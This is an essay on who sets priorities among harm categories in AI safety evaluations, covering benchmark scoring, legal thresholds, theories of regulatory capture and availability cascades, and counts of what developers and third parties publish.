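# Who sets the priorities in AI harm evaluation, and how those priorities are captured

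## How an AI evaluation gives weight to a kind of harm

An AI evaluation is a test or study of how an AI system behaves, and most safety evaluations test for ways the system could hurt people. An evaluator might send a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests and count how often it complies, or read the internal records of the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. It defines an audit more strictly, as an examination of a company's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then vouches that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Developers test their own systems (first-party evaluation), while governments, academics, benchmark makers and auditors test systems built by others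 (third-party evaluation).

Evaluators sort the harms they look for into harm categories, such as discrimination, cyberattack and loss of control (when people can no longer monitor or correct what an AI system does). A category's weight is how much it counts in the evaluation, by whatever means. Some categories get a thousand test questions, while others get none. Findings in some categories can delay a product's release, while findings in others get only a brief mention in a report.

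An AI evaluation could cover many kinds of harm. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into one database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
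| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
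| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralisation of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

Hardly any of the 74 frameworks covers close to all 24 subdomains; the average is eight, and the broadest covers 20. The database grew from about 770 entries at its first release in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). That growth came from adding more frameworks, many of which name the same dangers, so it is a poor measure of how many new dangers have appeared. The entries also include no estimate of likelihood or severity, so they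 can't be used to determine which of the 24 subdomains deserve the most testing.

Testing all 24 kinds of harm properly would cost too much. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons, is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report that covering its 12 categories took 24,000 prompts in English alone, from three contracted suppliers. Audits are slower. Brundage and colleagues allow a few weeks for the lightest of their four levels of audit and at least months for the next. They expect automation to reduce the cost but not eliminate it. For a few of the 24, such as governance failure or a race between developers, no set of prompts will reveal whether a chatbot is contributing to the harm.

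### Four points where weight enters

The first weighting decision is which categories of harm to include. A missing category has a weight of zero, and no later step can raise it. AILuminate's 12 categories include violent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate, and suicide and self-harm. AILuminate omits environmental impact because its makers regard it as untestable. It also omits bias because, MLCommons explains, the test consists of one prompt and one reply, whereas bias tends to show only over longer or repeated exchanges. A category can therefore be left out without any finding that it does little harm.

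A category on the list can still be optional. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models must always assess four risks and must also identify any others themselves. AILuminate has a milder version of this split. It classes sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral) as "contextual" hazards, and an organisation applying the standard may switch off either one if it does not matter for the product. Optional categories depend on someone choosing to fund them, so their weight may vary a good deal between evaluations.

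An evaluation also gives weight to a harm through its thresholds, the levels at which a result triggers some action or changes a grade. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, has been in effect since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Lowering it brought incidents with 51 to 100 victims into the definition, although such incidents had become no more likely or severe.

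AILuminate's thresholds have a different basis. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1 per cent of a system's replies be unsafe. The other four grades depend on a ratio:

relative ratio = system's share of unsafe replies ÷ reference share

The benchmark takes the two best-scoring systems among small, relatively open ones and uses the worse of their two shares as the reference share. A chatbot whose share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference earns "Good", and one at 3 times or more earns "Poor". These grades show how a chatbot compares with its peers. If both reference systems handled fraud badly, a chatbot that handled it equally badly would still get a "Good".

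Last, someone may combine the categories into a single score. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts in each of its 12 categories, and the overall score is the share of unsafe replies across all 12,000, so every category has a weight of one twelfth. A system with twelve unsafe replies, all about chemical weapons, gets the same overall score, 0.1 per cent, as a system with one unsafe reply in each category. Separate grades for each hazard would show the difference, but a buyer who reads only the overall grade would miss it. Ghosh and colleagues say that their taxonomy classifies hazardous content and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm.

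In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine AI companies in six domains, and the overall grade is the plain average of the six. Most of the domains cover company practices, such as governance or information sharing, and the one called "Current Harms" makes up a sixth of the overall grade. The experts weight the indicators within each domain as they see fit. If they weighted them equally, each of the four indicators under "Existential Safety" would carry about 4.2 per cent of the overall grade, and each of the ten under "Information Sharing" about 1.7 per cent. So even without stated weights, the number of indicators in a domain helps determine how much each one counts.

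### Who makes the decisions

Legislators directly decide how much weight some harms get. The EU's AI Act lists eight high-risk areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to employment and the administration of justice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025). These are areas of use, so the weight of a harm depends on where it happens. A biased hiring tool falls in a high-risk area. Personalised product suggestions face few or no rules, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

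Standards committees fill in the details that legislators leave open. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, that writes harmonised standards for the AI Act, and a firm that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. Government institutes influence priorities through how they spend their testing time. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Problems in categories that no institute examines are less likely to be fixed.

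CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the EU code developers also decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must set the level in advance. The MLCommons working group chose the hazards for its AILuminate benchmark by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers, and there was no period for public comment.

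Auditors and other outside raters shape one another's categories. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published safety plans, devised the four headings that the Future of Life Institute's panel now uses to grade those plans. Whoever commissions the work can also limit which harms it covers. MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts that reflected local knowledge in two categories, hate and sex-related crimes.

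Several of these deciders can act on the same category of harm. Cyber offence is one of the EU code's four compulsory risks, but each developer decides what level of that risk is acceptable. At least two groups therefore set the priority for cyberattacks, and a study that examines only the compulsory list will miss the developers' role.

### A worked example with invented numbers

One natural way to set weights is by expected harm: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. The idea is close to the legal one. In European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's page of definitions, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Written out for a category with several possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each and *h* its size:

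expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Suppose an evaluator tests two chatbots, A and B, on four categories of harm. Every number below is invented. The scores are the percentage of test prompts that each chatbot handled safely, and the sizes are in arbitrary units of harm.

| Category | Outcomes in a year (probability × size) | Expected harm | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 50% × 10 | 5 | 96 | 80 |
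| Privacy | 50% × 30 | 15 | 92 | 78 |
| Fraud | 80% × 25 | 20 | 88 | 80 |
| Cyberattack | 2% × 500, plus 1% × 5,000 | 60 | 64 | 90 |

With equal weights, A scores 85 and B scores 82, so A looks safer. The expected harms add up to 100, so they can be used as percentage weights: 5 for defamation, 15 for privacy, 20 for fraud and 60 for cyberattack. With those weights, A falls to 74.6 and B rises to 85.7, though neither chatbot's behavior has changed. The ranking reverses because B does better on cyberattack, which accounts for most of the expected harm, while A does better in the other three categories.

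However, the new ranking could easily be reversed. The worst outcome has an estimated probability of 1 per cent and accounts for five sixths of the expected harm from cyberattacks. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm from cyberattacks drops from 60 to 15, and A moves back in front by 83.3 to 82.2. Estimates of rare disasters can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Using expected harm gives an evaluator a reason for the weights, which equal weighting lacks, but it also makes the result depend on one doubtful number.

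Another assumption in the calculation is that a better test score means proportionally less harm, which may not be true. A chatbot that refuses 90 per cent of requests for help with an attack may do little to stop an attacker who keeps rephrasing the question.

### Salience, and the difference between error and capture

Salience is how much attention a risk gets from the press, the public or specialists. It can differ widely from expected harm, and it can influence an evaluation without anyone intending it to. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, suggest that deeper and costlier audits may suit the risks that stakeholders are more concerned about. That is reasonable if their concern matches the expected harm, but otherwise effort will go to the risks that worry people most rather than those likely to do the most harm.

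Specialists also have blind spots. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention when they publish models with the risks that researchers identified in an earlier version of the MIT repository and with reported incidents. Malicious use made up more than 22 per cent of the incidents, 17 per cent of the researchers' risks and only 4 per cent of the developers'. The paper suggests this is probably because fraud and manipulation depend on human behaviour, which is hard to foresee when building or studying a model. The comparison is a limited measure of harm because the incidents come from news reports, which partly reflect salience, and because counting incidents gives small and large harms the same weight.

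An evaluation can also give more weight to harms that are easier to measure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its "Current Harms" domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, and so probably understates harms that are hard to quantify, such as AI-associated psychosis and the concentration of power. One of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

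In cases like these, a weight can be too low without anyone having pushed it down. Capture is narrower: a particular group, by its own efforts, has steered a public decision away from the public interest and towards its own. Suppose a compulsory list omits fraud. If the drafters left it out because they could not think how to test for it, the omission was a mistake, but if they had planned to include it and the companies that would have borne the cost talked them out of it against the public interest, it was capture. Because the list looks the same either way, proving capture requires evidence of what people did and what effect it had.

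Governments, funders and campaigns can capture priorities too, not only companies. A government could press an institute to concentrate on threats to national security and give less attention to harms to the country's own citizens, and a funder or a campaign could press it to favour a particular cause. Lobbying alone doesn't show that priorities have been captured, since a group that argues for its own interest will sometimes bring the weight given to a harm closer to the expected harm.

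## Theories of why priorities drift away from harm

Most theories of why official priorities drift away from harm are older than modern AI. Economists, lawyers and psychologists developed them by studying railways, banks, schools and toxic waste. Some of these scholars blame organised interests, and others blame the way attention spreads. Another theory, about measurement, implies that priorities would drift even if everyone involved meant well.

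### Small groups with a lot at stake

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The state can offer an industry money, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer barriers to money, because they would have to share a subsidy with every new competitor.

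Voters put up with this because finding out about a policy takes time, and few policies cost any one voter much. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year, or roughly $25 per person. That was too little to make most people study oil policy, while an oil company had millions at stake and good reason to pay for lobbyists and campaigns. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten organised opponents and gets little thanks from voters, who hardly notice the saving.

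Companies face a smaller version of the same problem, because each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's conclusion that small groups of producers solve it more easily than consumers do. Each member of a small group has a large share of the total stake, as Wansley (2019) explains, and firms that deal with regulators year after year also build up useful knowledge and contacts.

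Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States with short railway hauls, where trucks competed best, tended to set lower limits, and states where many farmers owned trucks tended to set higher ones. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators were simply protecting the roads. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Interest groups probably mattered, but the result falls far short of showing that industry generally controls regulation. A later essay in ProMarket lists Stigler's famous statement of that claim first among his article's weaknesses, as an overclaim.

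In AI, a few developers would bear the direct cost of a compulsory test for fraud. The people whom fraudsters might cheat with a chatbot's help are numerous and scattered, and they don't know which of them will be cheated. Capture theory therefore predicts that harm categories that are expensive for developers will get less priority over time.

But a costly rule can also help large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but cost so much to follow that many smaller banks closed or sold up. A large AI developer might likewise welcome an expensive category of tests that its smaller rivals could not afford. Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) uses the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which firms get rules weakened. AI policy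 experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* named weak or absent rules among their main worries. Predicting whether a category of tests will gain or lose priority requires knowing what it costs the best-organised firms compared with everyone else.

### Too much information, and a shared outlook

A group can also influence officials without offering them anything. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) summarises the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of "information capture". American agencies must take all submissions into account, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complex material and get a favourable policy. Kwak also quotes the scholar Nicholas Bagley, who says that an agency acting in good faith may depend on the regulated firms for information and lack the means to check it. Suppose a developer sends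 a three-person institute 3,000 pages on why the institute's fraud test is invalid. The institute might drop the test because nobody there has time to answer. The theory predicts that harms will lose priority where developers hold most of the evidence and outsiders can't easily check it.

Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak argues that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle. A bank's lawyer who went to the same law school as the official, earns several times as much and sends children to the same school might meet all three conditions. Kwak cites an experiment in which players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the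 label at random. During a visit to a large bank in 2010, a bank regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the regulator for one of the new consumer-protection officials.

For AI, the theory predicts that evaluators who have worked at developers, or hope to, will tend to give less weight to the categories of harm that developers think unimportant. Other groups could also skew evaluators' priorities. Kwak notes that critics sometimes accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental campaigners. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose friends and funders all worry about one danger may overrate it.

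Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the difficulty in writing the paper was telling cultural capture apart from ideology, meaning officials who act on their own views of the world. An evaluator from industry who gives bias a low weight may have absorbed the industry's outlook, or may have reached that view independently from the evidence.

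### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that this habit can feed on itself. When people voice alarm about a risk, examples of it become easier to recall, which leads more people to voice alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and divide it into informational and reputational parts.

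In the informational part, people sincerely treat the beliefs of others as evidence. Suppose Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but trusts Ames, so he believes it too. Cotton would have dismissed the idea, but is persuaded because two people believe it. Douglas is persuaded by three, and Entin because all of his friends agree. Five people now hold the belief because of one person's opinion. This can happen only if most people have little reliable information of their own and some follow the crowd sooner than others, since otherwise they would all change their minds at once. A small piece of new information may overturn a consensus built this way.

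The reputational part of a cascade requires no change of belief. People say what will win them approval or keep them out of trouble. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may still sound worried, in case the public later decides it was dangerous and looks for someone to blame. This part spreads only if enough people are willing to say things in public that differ from their private views. Most real cascades combine the two parts.

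Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1978 frightening newspaper stories and a determined residents' campaign turned it into a national emergency. Most residents could not check the danger themselves and relied on neighbours and the press, while people who questioned the alarming data risked being called accomplices in a cover-up. The government moved hundreds of families out, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to that work. A 1982 federal study of 6,000 samples found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal, and follow-up health studies found no abnormal trends.

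The case illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Kuran and Sunstein chose it for its effect. They admit in a footnote that a vivid story exploits their readers' own reliance on the availability heuristic. Officials had also begun work on a waste law before the publicity started. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to real, long-ignored problems.

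Cascades can lead people to neglect other risks. In 1996 about 500,000 collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States, but the press seldom mentioned them. For AI, the theory predicts that priorities will shift from common, undramatic harms to categories with memorable incidents. The theory overlaps with capture theory, since companies and governments can set off a cascade on purpose, as campaigners can.

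### Whether public concern is a mistake

A gap between public concern and the number of people harmed need not be an error, though calling it "drift" assumes that concern should follow that number. When the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked ordinary people to estimate yearly deaths from various hazards, the answers were roughly in line with official figures. When asked how *risky* each hazard was, people also considered how much dread it inspired, whether those exposed had any control over it, and whether its harms and benefits fell fairly. Experts' ratings followed the death figures more closely. A person can know that skiing kills more people than a nearby chemical plant and still want stricter rules for the plant, because skiers choose their risk and the plant's neighbours don't.

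Sunstein disagreed, arguing that poor regulation wastes lives and money, and that both can be measured objectively, according to a summary of the dispute on the blog Subrealism (2015). In his view, lawmakers respond too readily to irrational fears, partly because they share their voters' biases, and the remedy is to rely on science, expertise and careful deliberation. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) adds that every precaution creates hazards of its own, so nobody can be cautious about everything. People who think they are being cautious are often guarding against whichever danger comes to mind most easily. AI evaluators face a similar choice, because time spent on a dreaded harm leaves less for other harms.

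Kuran and Sunstein's distinction between risk judgments (how big people think a danger is) and risk preferences (which dangers they mind most) resolves part of this disagreement. Slovic's finding is a good defence of preferences, but it doesn't justify a false belief about how often something happens. Preferences are also open to question. Kuran and Sunstein point out that people learn from those around them to find deaths from waste sites unforgivable and deaths from deer merely sad.

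One way to tell well-founded concern from a mistake would be to give people reliable figures and then ask them again, in private, to rank the harms. If they still rank biased hiring software above a more common harm because applicants cannot avoid it, an evaluator has a good reason to give it more weight. If their concern fades, it was probably a mistake. On this view, Slovic is right that deaths alone are too narrow a measure, and Sunstein is right that strong public concern doesn't justify a priority by itself.

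### Work that is easy to measure

In the 1980s American schools debated whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model in which this can happen.

The model has a principal, who sets the pay, and an agent, who divides effort between tasks. Cut down to two tasks, it can describe an AI evaluator who spends t₁ hours on cyberattack tests, which produce a score, and t₂ hours studying loss of human agency, which has no accepted test. The employer pays a fixed sum *b* plus a bonus at rate *a* on the measured work. The value of the job to the evaluator is then:

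value = a·t₁ + b − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½·r·a²·σ²

*C* is the personal cost of the hours worked. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, which rises with the evaluator's dislike of risk, *r*, and the random error in the score, σ². If the evaluator moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, *C* stays the same because total hours do. The last term also stays the same, but the bonus rises by *a*. The evaluator therefore gains by moving every hour to cyberattack tests whenever *a* is above zero, and loses nothing by splitting the hours as the employer asks if *a* is zero.

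A fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus, even when one of the tasks can be measured well. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks can't pull effort away from the unmeasurable ones.

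The theory predicts that hard-to-test categories of harm will lose priority whoever is in charge. A developer that wants a good benchmark grade will work on the categories in the benchmark, and an academic who needs publishable results will study what can be scored. The theory covers how people divide their effort, not how they draw up a list of harms. It extends to lists if the drafters expect to be judged by their results, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

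### Telling the theories apart

A low weight alone won't reveal its cause, but the theories predict different patterns.

| Theory | Categories likely to lose weight | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by pressure | Those costly to well-organised developers | The weight falls after lobbying, though a good test exists |
| Information capture | Those where developers hold most of the evidence | The weight recovers once the evaluator has its own experts |
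| Cultural capture | Those that people in the industry consider unimportant | Evaluators with and without industry ties set different weights on the same evidence |
| Informational cascade | Those without memorable incidents | Weights shift when reliable figures appear |
| Reputational cascade | Those that are unpopular to raise | Anonymous rankings differ from public ones |
| Measurement | Those that are hard to test | All kinds of evaluators neglect them until someone invents a good test |

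The most useful cases for testing these theories are those where two of them make different predictions. If it is easy to check whether a chatbot repeats personal data from its training but expensive to fix the problem, capture theory predicts that this category will lose priority, while measurement theory predicts that it will keep it. The predictions are reversed for a harm that is hard to test for but cheap for developers to fix. Comparing evaluators also helps. If developers, academics and critics of the industry all neglect the same category, lobbying is an unlikely explanation, although a shared outlook could still explain it.

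### What it takes to prove capture

Even a pattern that fits capture theory would not satisfy Carpenter and Moss, who think that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. Stigler recommended working out the true purpose of a law from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reply, following the economist Roger Noll, that every policy leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They set three conditions for a claim of capture:

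- The claimant must give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
- Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- The industry must have intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

If a draft list of compulsory tests includes privacy and the final list does not, a critic alleging capture would first have to explain why privacy belonged there, perhaps by publishing estimates of expected harm that others could dispute. If the critic also counts dread or unfairness, as Slovic's work might justify, the critic has to say how much they count, because otherwise they could be used to justify any list. Comparing the drafts would show that privacy was removed, but the critic would also need letters, minutes or testimony showing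 that developers pressed for the deletion and that the drafters made it at least partly for that reason. Showing that developers had a motive or saved money would not be enough. The same conditions apply to any other group accused of capture.

Carpenter and Moss are just as strict about cultural capture. Evaluators who have come to share the industry's outlook count as captured only if firms set out to change their views for the firms' own benefit and the public is worse off as a result.

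Few cases fully meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation, which kept new competitors out for decades, probably comes closest, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, because companies seldom leave a record of working against the public interest, but they think false accusations of capture are currently the more common problem.

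They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping the rules or replacing them entirely, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the benefit of the rules but not eliminated it. If developers did get privacy removed from a list that still covers cyberattacks and fraud, the list might well be worth keeping, and the remedy would be to put privacy back.

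## Counts of what AI evaluators test

If official priorities drift away from harm, evaluators are likely to neglect some harm categories. One way to check is to count tests and published results. A count can show where effort goes, but not why, or whether the neglected categories do more harm than the popular ones, because a category with few tests may be dangerous, harmless or just hard to measure.

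### Tests that existed by the end of 2023

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), who all worked at Google DeepMind, itself a developer of AI systems, made an early count in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They found more than 200 safety evaluations run on generative AI systems (which produce text, images, sound or video) and published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They sorted these into six risk areas. Ninety-five dealt with representation and toxicity, which covers unfair portrayals of groups and abusive content. Far fewer dealt with malicious use, harm to human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm.

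Even the most heavily tested area was tested narrowly. In 23 per cent of the 95, evaluators measured bias by checking whether a system associated certain jobs with men and others with women. This practice comes partly from two datasets, Winogender and Winobias, which researchers built to study how software works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later reused them as general tests of bias in large language models, and other researchers copied the gender-and-job design in new tests for image generators. Evaluators tested far less for bias by age, religion or disability.

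This result required no lobbying. Rauh and colleagues note that developers are especially likely to reuse existing tests when working to tight deadlines. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, bonuses draw workers towards measurable tasks. Here, the availability of a ready-made test has a similar effect.

The same review found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video, although convincing voice generators already existed. Rauh and colleagues think evaluators focused on text because so many people were using text systems, not because anyone had judged text to be the most harmful medium. Most evaluators also examined a system's output in isolation. Few studied what happened when people used the system, so harms that develop over months of use, such as dependence on a chatbot, mostly went untested.

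### What developers publish about their own models

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers and outsiders publish about the social effects of particular models. Their paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 post-release sources. Of the post-release sources, 211 came from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 from developers that had tested their own models alongside other companies'.

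Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored the material from 0 to 3 in seven categories. A 0 meant no evaluation, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as "We check for X". A 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could get a 1 just by naming the type of chip or the training time, because others might be able to estimate the cost from that. Pairs of volunteers independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them.

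In the table, a third-party result is one outside evaluation of one model in one category. "Labour" means the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data and screen harmful content.

| Category | Release reports that cover it (of 186) | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 154 |
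| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Sensitive content comes first in both columns and accounts for about half of all third-party results. Outsiders published nothing on labour, since only the developer knows who labelled the data and on what terms. Outsiders also can't calculate environmental impact without knowing how much computing the developer used. More third-party testing would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

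First-party reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because of how missing coverage is scored. A developer whose report has nothing on privacy gets a 0, whereas if no outsider has tested the model for privacy, there is no evaluation to score. The 0.77 also appears to include results that developers published after release, which tend to be more detailed. The average for release reports alone is about 0.56, or about 1.7 without the zeros. So developers that cover a category give less detail than outsiders, but the bigger difference is how often developers publish nothing on a category.

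Third-party evaluators mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular. Reuel and colleagues consider the neglect of less prominent models a blind spot. But a popular model can hurt many people, so an evaluator who set priorities by expected harm would also concentrate on popular models.

Developers are also reporting less than they used to, especially about environmental impact. The yearly averages below come from the paper's quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models.

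| Year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Environmental cost | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 2025 (first three quarters) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies, so new developers that publish little could explain only part of the fall. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. The fall in bias reporting may not last, since the average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

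This study can't show whether developers dropped social harms in order to concentrate on catastrophic ones. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with the UK's AI Security Institute and with two specialist testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The scores also measure only what developers published. A company that shortened its section on bias may have spent the time on tests for biological weapons, may have done less testing, or may have run the same bias tests as before and kept the results private.

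### The reasons people in the field gave

To find out why reporting was so uneven, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional contacts and planned to show them charts of the results before asking for explanations. The answers are useful evidence of motives, but the group was small and had seen the results before explaining them.

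Several of the reasons were commercial or political. One company employee said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies did not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything." Another said bias got reasonable consideration but, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." The same person said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us."

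Concern for reputation can encourage testing as well as discourage it. A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxic content because it fits their usual way of managing risk, while bias is less closely tied to their reputation. An offensive chatbot reply can embarrass its maker within hours, whereas a high carbon emissions figure does so only if somebody publishes it.

Other interviewees blamed the difficulty of measurement. One found sensitive content easier to define and measure than the other categories, which seemed "fairly nebulous", and another said that designing new evaluation methods takes a lot of time.

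Environmental cost is the best category for separating these explanations. Developers reported it in some detail in 2022, so difficulty of measurement can't easily explain why they had almost stopped by 2025. Academic and non-profit developers averaged 1.50 and 1.33 on environmental cost, against 0.59 for companies, though those two groups together released only 20 of the models. Both facts suggest that incentives matter, but they don't establish capture, because a company can stop publishing its own emissions without influencing any public decision.

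Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods. That is plausible for privacy but less convincing for labour, since their own appendix lists three established sets of standards for judging the working conditions of people who do this kind of work. A developer that wanted to report on labour could have started with those.

If regulation prompts testing, it matters which harms officials write about. Researchers at MIT used a language model to rate about 1,000 laws and policy documents from the AGORA database against the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The most widely covered subdomains were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, centralisation of power and environmental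 harm.

Environmental harm therefore gets little attention from officials as well as from developers. Privacy, by contrast, is one of the most common subjects in the documents but appears in only 17 per cent of release reports, so official attention doesn't guarantee a published test. Most of the documents are American government proposals, so many may never have obliged developers to act. The ratings are also rough, because the language model tended to overrate coverage in documents that used the vocabulary of governance.

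### Tests that ignore severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81 per cent) test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance. These typically use something like a fixed list of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of a familiar problem, and five test for problems known from other areas of machine learning. Only two look for dangers that nobody had foreseen.

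In 166 of the benchmarks, or 79 per cent, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. A chatbot's insult to a user and its instructions for making a nerve agent would each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, and they describe their counts as indicative. Small errors in the percentages would not change the finding that most benchmarks do not distinguish levels of severity.

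Yu and colleagues also show how a benchmark result changes when it takes account of what people actually ask. Their formula is:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused sexual requests (82.6 per cent) nearly as often as violent or extremist ones (84.7 per cent). But in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 5.9 per cent of requests were sexual and 0.8 per cent were violent or extremist. Estimated exposure, the share of all requests that fall in a category and are not refused, is therefore about 1.03 per cent for sexual content, between eight and nine times the 0.12 per cent for violence and extremism.

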